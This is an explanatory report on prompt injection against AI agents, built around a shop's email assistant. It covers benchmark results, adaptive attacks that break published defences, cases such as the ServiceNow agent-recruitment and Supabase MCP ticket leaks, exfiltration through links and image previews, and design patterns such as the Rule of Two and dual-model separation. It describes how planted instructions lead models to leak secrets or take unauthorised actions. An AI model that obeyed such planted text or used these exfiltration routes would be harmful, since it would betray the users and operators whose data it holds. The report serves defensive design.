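The two benchmarks give different results on whether a delay helps the attacker. Li and colleagues' delayed attacks succeeded more often on average than their immediate ones. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 22.9% of immediate attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, compared with only 8.3% of those through memory and 3.3% of those through the schedule. Qwen was more vulnerable to attacks through the schedule than to immediate ones. A shop therefore can't use a model's resistance to a hostile email today to predict how it will handle a note about that email next month.

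Planted text can also spread between unconnected assistants. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates groups of people who exchange documents and each use a private assistant to read and write them. An assistant that has saved the planted text may copy it into its user's next report, which a colleague's assistant then reads. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60–80% of the assistants, even with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, and passed through as many as eight hand-offs. The main version of the attack needed the assistants to send their documents to an outside service run by the attacker, so strict limits on outgoing traffic would block that step.

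### Can instructions protect a secret?

The simplest defence is to tell the model to be careful. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how well this works when an agent holds a secret while reading a page that an attacker controls. They gave the agent a fake access token, told it never to reveal the token or send it anywhere except one trusted address, and then asked it to summarise a web page. The agent could finish the task or send data to any address it chose, but the sending function only recorded the attempt and sent nothing. An attack counted as a success if the agent kept the secret when the page was clean and leaked it when the page contained the injection.

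GPT-4o never leaked the token in 200 trials covering ten types of openly worded attack. The researchers then presented the same leak as a routine part of the work, using eight page designs, including a plain one for comparison. GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of those trials, and in every trial for two of the designs. The leak rate rose by a large amount for five of the six models in the study. The sixth, a small Mistral model, had already leaked in 26% of the openly worded trials, and its rate hardly changed.

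Small differences in wording had a large effect. Five paraphrases of one successful design had success rates from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker can try several paraphrases and keep the best. With three chosen at random from the five, the chance that at least one would work was about 96%. Finding a new design was much harder, and 13 pages that the researchers wrote from scratch failed in all 130 trials. A page that works is therefore valuable to an attacker, who can easily adapt it.

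The secrecy rule did very little to prevent leaks. GPT-4o leaked in 31.9% of the reworded trials with the rule and in 38.1% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the page's request as part of the job, rather than weighing it against the rule and deciding to break the rule. When they expanded the rule to list forbidden behaviours and added that the token must not leave "in any form", the leaks stopped. But when they removed that catch-all phrase and kept the list, the model leaked in 48.8% of trials. An operator can't know in advance which phrase the protection depends on.

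The study used GPT-4o and smaller models, all much older than the best systems of 2026, and each agent made only one decision. The researchers also tried some of the successful attack designs on the ChatGPT product, which didn't reveal the secret in any of the 48 valid trials. They couldn't tell whether the cause was a newer model, a filter or a stricter system prompt. The result is encouraging, but it's consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 7%.

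Instructions had equally uneven effects on delayed attacks. When Xu and colleagues added general advice to treat saved text with caution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell for none of the 66 delayed attacks, but its score on users' ordinary tasks dropped by 9.3 percentage points. The same advice raised the success rate of attacks through Qwen's memory from 52.8% to 72.2%. In a separate test, the researchers told the agents that they could inspect their saved files and delete anything suspicious, but none deleted or corrected any entries.

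### The limits of training and filters

Developers can also train a model to ignore injections by using examples of them. Rahman and Kim tested a small Llama model trained with one such method, SecAlign. The model resisted a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the version without this training obeyed every time. But it still leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials with the reworded pages. SecAlign's developers designed it for models that answer in text, so an agent with tools was a harder test than they intended.

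A defence can look strong because its developers tested it only on existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules). They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Their automated attacks worked by trying a message, scoring the result and using the score to write a better message. Only 2% of a fixed set of attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a later relative of SecAlign, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers used plenty of computing power and sometimes a detector's confidence score, which an outsider writing to the shop wouldn't see. But they also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who often had little feedback, and together the participants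 broke every defence in the scenarios they tried.

Filters that are trained models have the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, and the search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful messages looked like company procedures, so a detector strict enough to block them would also block many real procedures. Lists of forbidden phrases do even worse, and David C advises against relying on them because an attacker can rephrase a message in endless ways.

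A filter can work well when it is built to look for a specific kind of attack. Rahman and Kim asked a separate model whether each page contained an instruction to disclose, encode or send a secret, and it flagged all 80 hostile pages and no clean ones. However, the question closely matched the attacks, and nobody was trying to fool the filter. Li and colleagues tested a more general monitor that checked tool outputs and blocked unsafe writes to memory and skills. It reduced the average attack success rate across four models from 31.8% to 16.4%.

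Filters are still worth using if they don't block too much ordinary mail. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks, and many attackers who write to the shop will make only one clumsy attempt. But filtering the emails first doesn't make it safe to give the assistant a more dangerous function.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Reported resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI credits training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for successful attacks. The test also uses GPT-Red, so its results may apply less well to attackers who use other methods.

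Gray Swan, an outside security firm, tests companies' models by repeatedly subjecting them to the same kind of attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the results from Anthropic's July system card. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own earlier test, 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's figure is an average per attempt, so it isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's 20.0%, which allows the attacker 15 attempts.

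If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Opus 5, making 15 attempts raised the attacker's success rate tenfold, to 2.0%. This is somewhat lower than the 3% or so given by the formula, probably because some scenarios resist every attempt while others are easier to break.

A low success rate can also add up across many messages. If the shop received 1,000 hostile emails, each as likely to succeed as a single attempt in Gray Swan's test (0.2%), about two would succeed on average. The shop might receive far fewer, and most would be less skilful than the test's attacks. But two successful emails could do serious damage if the assistant can issue refunds of any size.

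How often attacks succeed also depends on where the model works. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on and no extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

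A good score may partly reflect safeguards added around the model. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of about 31% against Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, which fell to 0.5% when Anthropic turned on additional safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 0% for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, apparently with such safeguards on. A shop that uses the same model in its own harness may not have those safeguards, and results from browser tests may not carry over to its inbox.

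### Could a better model solve the problem?

OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a person can, but says this won't always be feasible or affordable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more pessimistic in their design-patterns paper, doubting that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable safety guarantees.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is closer to the second view. David C, its technical director for platforms research, doubts that a full fix will come and tells organisations to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

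These positions are largely compatible because they set different standards. OpenAI compares a model with a person, and the shop already accepts that an employee will sometimes believe a false story. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want a guarantee that covers every message anyone could write. A model could be harder to fool than any employee and still not meet that standard.

The recent system cards support OpenAI's optimism about rates. They are weaker evidence that greater intelligence improves those rates, since OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to training against attacks. Li and colleagues also compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model, and the largest was the most vulnerable to all three kinds of delayed attack. These models are small by current standards, but the result shows that a more capable model isn't automatically safer.

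Attackers can also practise on a model in a way they can't on a person. They can rent the same model, test thousands of messages privately, and send the shop only the one that worked best. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may expose them. Logging helps only if they practise on the shop's own assistant. However, a message that works on a bare model may fail against a product with additional safeguards, as it did in the ChatGPT trials.

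Better judgement also can't make up for a fact that is missing from the context. If a customer claims that a manager approved a refund and the assistant has no record to check, even an excellent model has to guess or refuse. If it refuses every claim it can't verify, customers with genuine claims have to wait for an employee.

The shop should choose a model that resists injections well and also plan for when one succeeds. According to David C, a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the assistant's tools. The shop should therefore work out what the author of a hostile email could do if they could look up any order, send any reply and refund any payment themselves.

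## Which kinds of access should not meet in one agent?

Someone could use a hostile email to make the shop's assistant look up Ben's order and send the details to a stranger. The theft depends on three of the assistant's abilities: it reads email from strangers, it can open any order, and it can send replies. An assistant with only two of these abilities couldn't complete the theft.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its usual name. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an exit, which is any path by which data can leave the system. Rahman and Kim attribute the token leaks in their experiments to the same three ingredients.

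Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts by mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But no vendor can do this for a user who connects one company's email tool to another's file tool, and Willison tells those users to avoid the combination. He distrusts the filters that companies sell as an alternative, because catching 95% of attacks counts as a failure in web security.

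### Harm without an exit

The trifecta describes data theft, but a manipulated agent can do other damage. If the shop removes the assistant's reply function, the assistant can no longer email Ben's record to anyone, but a hostile email can still trigger a refund. If the assistant could also cancel orders, a hostile email could make it cancel all of them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers these cases too. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in a session:

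- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a record or an account balance. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a fresh session partway through, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously. Its actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check.

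OpenAI uses a pairing from older security work. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The three schemes line up like this:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Source and sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker gets in | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs | Source |
| What the agent can reach | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems | Not a separate element |
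| What does the harm | An exit | An exit or a change of state | Sink |

OpenAI's pairing fits a fraudulent refund most directly, since the email is the source and the refund function is the sink. But almost every useful agent has at least one of each, so a rule against combining them would forbid nearly all useful agents. OpenAI instead tries to make sure that agents don't take dangerous actions or transmit sensitive data silently or without safeguards.

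Meta's rule is easier to apply, but it depends on what the developer counts as sensitive. A developer might leave a function that edits delivery notes out of [B] because it looks harmless. An attacker could then use it to tell the courier to leave Ben's parcel at a different house. Meta illustrates the rule with invented agents and reports no tests of it. It also says the rule doesn't cover the agent's ordinary mistakes or less serious results of an injection, such as false statements in an answer.

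### Removing one ability at a time

The table applies Meta's three properties to the assistant's four functions.

| Function | Brings in untrusted content | Reaches private data or a sensitive system | Sends or changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an email | Yes | Yes, because emails contain personal details | No |
| Look up an order | Yes, in the delivery note | Yes | No |
| Refund a payment | No | Yes | Yes |
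| Send a reply | No | No | Yes |

An attacker can steal a customer's record through an agent that can fetch email, look up orders and send replies. To steal money, the attacker needs only an agent that can fetch email and issue refunds, because the refund function both accesses a sensitive system and changes it.

The shop could keep out untrusted content by stopping the assistant from reading anything that customers write. Customers would request a return on a form, choosing the order and the reason from fixed lists, and the harness would strip the delivery notes from order records. The assistant could then keep its other functions with little risk of injection. But it could no longer work through the inbox, which is the job the shop has for it. Ordinary code could also process the forms without a language model. Meta suggests a milder version for a personal email assistant, which would read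 only messages from trusted senders, but that doesn't help a shop whose customers are mostly strangers.

Removing private data and sensitive systems would mean taking away the assistant's access to order lookup and refunds. It could still explain the return policy or how to assemble a lamp, but it couldn't tell Ana where her parcel is. The inbox is private too, so the harness would have to start a new context for every email, as described earlier.

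If the shop removes the assistant's ability to send or change anything, the assistant can still read each email, look up the order, draft a reply and propose a refund, but an employee has to check and send each reply and issue the refund. The assistant also can't answer anyone overnight. It keeps most of its usefulness, since reading emails and finding the right order probably take more time than pressing "send".

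The harness could send some replies automatically, but only to the address stored with the order. A stranger who quotes Ben's order number can still influence what the assistant writes to Ben, so Ben might receive a genuine message from the shop with a link to a fake payment page. To prevent this, the shop could have the model choose from replies that staff have written and leave unusual questions to the employee.

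An agent can also have different properties at different times. In Meta's example, an agent starts with access to the internet but no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The shop's assistant could search the web for a safety recall on a lamp, lose its web access, and then open Ana's order and draft a reply. The harness must not restore web access later in that session, because the web pages' text is still in the context.

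### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

Each agent in a system can look safe on its own even when the agents together have all three properties. The security firm AppOmni demonstrated this with Now Assist, a set of AI agents from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle support tickets.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, deployed one agent that read and categorised tickets and another that could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket containing an instruction to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new one, with permission to look for other agents to help if the agent reading it couldn't do this itself.

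When an administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, it recruited the second. Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who started the interaction, so the second agent could open the confidential ticket even though the attacker couldn't. It copied the text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email records out of the system.

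Three default settings let the agents find each other. The underlying model supported discovery of other agents, and ServiceNow both marked each published agent as discoverable and grouped agents in the same chat channel into one team. AppOmni says users often don't realise this grouping has happened.

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as intended. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him saying much the same, that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to turn it on themselves.

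ServiceNow has a commercial reason for the default, since it sells specialised agents that cooperate on larger tasks. AppOmni also has a commercial interest, because it sells a product that monitors these agents, but its main recommendation doesn't require that product. An administrator can put agents in separate teams so that an agent that reads strangers' tickets can't call one that changes records. When the shop checks an agent against the Rule of Two, it should therefore include the functions of every other agent it can call.

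### The Supabase support ticket

A single tool can also supply the whole combination. Supabase, a database company, publishes software that connects its databases to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how a support ticket could make this software leak a database. Willison (2025) quotes their account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

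In one scenario, a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, filed by an attacker, contains instructions for Cursor to read a private table of integration tokens (credentials that connect the company's software to other services) and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. Cursor may obey, which would let the attacker read the tokens in the ticket.

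The attack relied on the key Cursor connected with, called service_role, which bypasses the row-level access rules that restrict everyone else. According to Pomerium, a vendor of access controls, customers could only create their own tickets and messages, and human support staff had no rights to the sensitive tables. A stranger's message therefore reached an agent with far more access than the employee who would normally have answered it.

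In this attack, the agent leaked data by writing it to a database record that the attacker was allowed to read, so it didn't need to send an email or a request to an outside website. An organisation that looks for leaks only in its network traffic could miss this one, which is a good reason for the Rule of Two to treat changing state and communicating as one property.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer had reported a leak through this software and that the database still enforced its row-level rules, although the connection in the demonstration had higher privileges. But Supabase largely accepts the criticism. It had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow embedded commands and had experimented with models to detect dangerous content, but these measures only reduced the risk. Supabase now advises developers never to connect an agent directly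 to production data, the live data of a working service.

### How links and images carry data out

Willison argues that an agent has almost limitless ways to send data out, since even an image or a link can do it. A web address can contain any text, and the server at that address receives it. In a harmless example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, ChatGPT uses the fact that a user lives in London to offer a link to a car-search page whose address ends in "London". If the user clicks the link, the car-search company learns their city.

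The user doesn't have to click anything when the address belongs to an image. If a manipulated model includes such an image in its answer, the program that displays the answer automatically fetches the image, which sends the address to the attacker's server. Johann Rehberger reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. According to his Embrace The Red blog post, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft changed Bing Chat that May so that it generally couldn't load such images, while OpenAI showed little interest in a fix at the time.

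Chat programs often do something similar with ordinary links, opening them to display a title and a preview picture. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how an assistant in Slack could leak private data just by posting a link. Software that posts messages to Slack can turn these previews off.

*Silent Egress* (2026) measured how well an attack through automatic previews works on a local test system. The attack caused an unintended network request about 89% of the time, while the assistant kept giving the user normal-looking answers. Checks on the text of the answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The paper also tested splitting the stolen data across several requests, so that a filter examining each one separately would see only a fragment. This reduced the measured leak rate by 73%, so an attacker who hides the data this way loses much of the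 attack's reliability. The shop would learn more by monitoring its assistant's network traffic than by reading the assistant's answers.

### Allowlists and Safe Url

An allowlist lists the destinations that an agent may contact, and the network blocks everything else. The shop's assistant needs a very short one, since its four functions contact only the mail service, the order database and the payment provider. Developers who use Codex can restrict which domains it may contact and which kinds of web request it may make.

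An agent that browses the web needs far more destinations. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites have redirects, so an address can begin at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which users may learn to click through without thinking. Data can also leak through a permitted site that lets its users publish things. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's MCP server in which an agent reads a public issue that the attacker filed, opens private code and leaks it in a pull request (a proposed change to a project), all without the data having to leave GitHub.

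OpenAI has changed its rules on links several times. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers at the security firm Radware used one email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data from a user's Gmail account. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer couldn't have seen the leak on its own network. OpenAI responded by barring ChatGPT from modifying the web addresses it was given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* report showed that this rule wasn't enough, and OpenAI fixed the weakness on 16 December 2025.

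OpenAI's current check, Safe Url, looks at the exact address instead of judging whether the site is trustworthy. A separate program, which has no access to anyone's conversations, scans the public web and records the addresses it finds. The agent may open a recorded address automatically, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is much less likely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another way or shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation. Some site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites.

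This protects against data leaking quietly through the URL itself. OpenAI says the protection doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. It also wouldn't stop the assistant from putting Ben's address in the body of an email from the shop's inbox.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Users who need stricter protection can block more of the ways data could leave ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode as an optional setting for organisations' accounts on 13 February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads, and ChatGPT may not show images in its ordinary answers.

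Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of the design because it relies on fixed rules, which an attacker can't change through persuasion. He thinks exits are by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful. He also points out that the setting's existence implies that, without it, ChatGPT doesn't robustly stop determined attackers from stealing data.

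OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page lists the mode's limits. The mode doesn't keep injections out of the content ChatGPT reads, so text in a saved web page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't escape, because connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques may still pose a risk. The mode doesn't change Codex's network access or ChatGPT's memory, and a user can turn it off for a single chat.

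In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators still choose which apps members can use in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises them not to allow any action in an app they don't trust. Even in a trusted app, it advises against allowing actions that write data unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. This advice would have ruled out the agent's write in the Supabase demonstration, which went to a ticket that the attacker could read.

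The security firm Check Point later found a gap in Lockdown Mode. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), chats could leak through web page previews in the desktop app until OpenAI fixed the problem on 18 September. Brinsa (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* that the mode's list of restrictions had never mentioned these previews. A setting that blocks known ways for data to leave one by one will miss any that its designers overlook. A sandbox that allows network access only to named destinations would be safer, but a general-purpose assistant is hard to confine that way.

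### Refund caps, read-only access and reversible actions

The assistant may still need to issue refunds. The shop can then limit the damage with rules in the harness or the broker, where they hold no matter what the model writes. Suppose the shop caps each automatic refund at *c* and allows *n* of them a day, and an employee notices a fraud after *d* days. The most the shop can lose is

loss ≤ *c* × *n* × *d*

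With a cap of £40 per refund, a limit of 20 refunds a day and three days before anyone notices, the shop can lose at most £2,400. The daily limit has to cover all customers together, because an attacker could get around a per-customer limit by opening more accounts. But a low overall limit lets an attacker use up the day's refunds and make honest customers wait, so the shop should alert an employee well before the assistant reaches the limit.

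Rate limits can slow the theft of data too. An assistant that can open only one order per email can't copy the whole customer list in response to a single message. This limit protects less when one record is valuable enough to target.

Read-only access stops an agent from changing or deleting data. Supabase offers a mode that runs every query as a database user without write permission, so a manipulated agent can't alter a record, whatever query it sends. This also blocks the route by which data leaked in the support-ticket demonstration. But the agent can still read private data, and Supabase still considers prompt injection the main risk in this mode. If the same agent can send web requests through another tool, it can still leak that data.

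The shop can make some actions reversible. It could hold each refund for a day before paying it, or move cancelled orders to an archive where an employee can restore them. It can't recover an email once a stranger has received it, but it could delay outgoing mail for an hour to give an employee a chance to stop it. Where the shop can't delay or undo an action, it has more reason to require approval first.

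### What a reviewer needs to see

Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person supervises it. Supervision works only if the reviewer sees the exact action the harness will carry out. For a reply, the reviewer needs to see the full text, the real recipient and every web address in full. For a refund, they need the amount, the order and any earlier refunds, all taken from the shop's own records. The model's explanation isn't a safe basis for the decision, because the email that produced a false refund may also have shaped the explanation.

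Supabase warns users to check that no part of a request is off screen, where an attacker could hide something. The reviewer also needs to know what led to the request. A £35 refund looks routine until the employee sees that the only evidence for it is the customer's claim, in an email, that a manager approved it. Even then, the employee may have to call the manager or ask for a photograph of the lamp.

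Approval fatigue is harder to solve. If one email in a thousand is hostile, the employee will approve about 999 harmless drafts for every one they need to stop. Supabase recommends that users approve each tool call by hand, but says they will tire of it and cautions them about the "always approve" option. Meta likewise says its own rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

Products also make approval easy to switch off. AppOmni recommends supervision for any ServiceNow tool that can change records or send email, but another ServiceNow setting, off by default, can override this and let all of an agent's tools run without asking. Costello told AdExchanger that human review was the only way to fix the problem he had found, and acknowledged that it would undercut the automation customers want. In 2026, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic made auto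 mode, which spares users from approving each action, the default in Claude Code on several plans.

The shop can reduce the risk of fatigue by asking for approval less often. Without approval, its assistant could issue refunds of up to £40 within the daily limit, and the harness could send staff-written replies to the address on the order. An employee would review only larger refunds and replies the model wrote, and would have time to examine each one. However, some small false claims would get through, and a customer with an expensive broken lamp would have to wait until someone was at work.

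## Can a model use untrusted text without letting it choose the actions?

Meta's Rule of Two makes an agent safer by removing an ability. The shop could instead keep every ability but divide them between two models, so that the one that reads a stranger's email can't issue refunds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle behind such designs, which is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that changes a system, spends money or sends information to someone else. The agent's answers can also do harm, because they can contain text that later misleads another model or a link that leaks data.

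The principle assumes that any injection might work. In a post on Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper, Willison argues that anyone who gets text into a prompt should be treated as having complete control over what the model produces next, including its tool calls. By this standard, the design has to be secure even if every injection succeeds.

### Menus, plans and separate readers

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

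In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a list of actions that a developer wrote in advance, and it never sees what the action returns. If a customer wants to change her password, the model selects the link to the settings page and the harness displays it. Text in emails and database records can't manipulate the model because the model never reads it. The customer's own message can still influence the choice, but only among actions the developer considered safe. This restriction makes the model much less useful, since it can't look something up and then explain it.

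Context minimisation removes the user's message once the model has acted on it. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the harness deletes the message, and the model writes its offer from the query's results alone. The demand for a discount is no longer in the context, but anything the model carried over from the message still is. In a medical chatbot, the model's summary of a patient's symptoms could contain an injection, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the summary too or giving it a fixed format with no free text.

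In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted content, and the harness allows no others. Text that arrives later can affect a call's arguments but can't add a call. This is weak protection when the tools are broad. An assistant that tidies a user's files might plan only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

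The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model instance and then combines the results. If an agent has to send this month's invoices to the accountants, a separate instance can read each file and answer yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a wrong answer about itself and be sent to the accountants, as a forged invoice would, but it can't affect the answer about any other file. The combining step has to be ordinary code, or a model that receives only answers in a checked format, because otherwise the malicious text could reach it through one of the answers.

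The dual-model pattern uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. Code-then-execute extends this by having the planning model write its whole plan as a program. Much of the later research builds on these two patterns.

### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using a privileged model and a quarantined model. The privileged model takes the user's instructions, plans, and calls tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, which he calls the controller and which would be part of the shop's harness, runs the tools and carries data between the two models.

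He illustrates the pattern with a user who asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email and asks the controller to store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name, without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller replaces the name with the email's text, sends it to the quarantined model, and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
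5. The privileged model writes a reply that introduces the summary and includes `$VAR2`. The controller replaces the name with the summary on the user's screen.

The privileged model can pass a variable to a tool, to the quarantined model or to the user, but it sees only the variable's name. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is exactly one of those categories and show it to the privileged model.

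The user still reads whatever the quarantined model wrote. A manipulated summary could include the user's private data as encoded text and promise a funny picture if they paste it into a certain website. The user might also paste hostile text into their own request, which the privileged model trusts. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it is harder to build, is less pleasant to use, and fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

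Storing a value in a variable also doesn't make it correct. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a privileged model has the quarantined model find an email address in a document and store it in a variable, then sends a message to that address. If an attacker wrote the document, the message could go to the attacker. In 2025, Willison added a note that Google DeepMind's CaMeL system addressed a flaw in his proposal. CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern and labels data so software can check where a value came from before a tool uses it.

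### "Send today's schedule to my boss"

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use this request to compare designs. Suppose the user's boss is John Doe, and a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation for today. Its description contains instructions for any assistant to forward the user's latest emails to an outside address and to tell John that a supplier's new bank details are approved.

In an ordinary agent loop, the invitation enters the context before the model has written any email, so either instruction could work. With a fixed plan, the model commits to two calls before it sees the calendar:

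```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The harness doesn't forward the emails because the plan doesn't include that call. The invitation can't change the recipient either, since the model wrote John's address before reading the invitation. But the model fills in the blank after reading it, and may include the sentence about the bank details.

With two models, the privileged model has the controller store the calendar as one variable, store the quarantined model's formatted schedule as another, and send the second variable to John. The stranger can again change only the schedule's text. If the user then makes another request, the privileged model can safely plan again because its context still contains only variable names. Under the fixed plan, the invitation is now in the planning model's context, so the harness would have to start a new context before the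 model could safely make another plan.

In the third design, the privileged model writes a program, which calls a quarantined model in its second line:

```
events = calendar.read(today)
schedule = quarantined_model("List these by time", events)
email.write(schedule, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The whole sequence exists before any of it runs, so other software can check it first. A longer program can also contain loops and conditions, which a simple list of calls can't. The email's text is no safer than before. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such defences, reaches the same result for dual-model agents in general. An injection can't add a call, but it can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

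A false sentence about bank details could do serious damage because John would receive it from a colleague he trusts. The email's text matters even more when the recipient is the attacker. For example, a user might ask the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. The recipient is fixed, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hidden instruction in that email could make the assistant look up other sensitive information and encode it in invisible characters in the reply.

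The harness could protect John by building the schedule without a model and including only the start and end times. He would then know when the user is busy but not why. If the harness also copied the appointment titles, it would copy whatever the stranger had typed as a title, even though no model had read it.

### When the next step depends on the document

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email and calendar assistant rarely needs untrusted text to decide which actions to take, so following a flexible enough plan would barely limit it. But some requests can't be planned in advance. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, give the example of asking an agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. The model can't plan the actions before reading the email, and if it plans them afterward, the email's text determines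 what it does.

Such requests may be uncommon in some settings. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) examined the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use copies of websites such as shops and forums. They judged that a fixed program could complete 81% of the tasks without any model reading the pages. The other 19% needed a quarantined model to interpret text, but none needed a new plan partway through. For this count, they assumed that every website has a complete and trustworthy programming interface, but most don't. WebArena also probably has few tasks like "deal with my inbox", because benchmark tasks need clear goals.

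Many tasks fall between these extremes, because the agent needs some facts from a document but not its instructions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that fixes software bugs. Anyone can file a bug report, so the report is untrusted. But without it, the privileged agent has to guess what is wrong, perhaps among thousands of files.

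Their solution extends Willison's exception for fixed categories. The quarantined side may return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can carry an instruction because none can hold a sentence. The researchers also limit how many values the quarantined side can return at once, since a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

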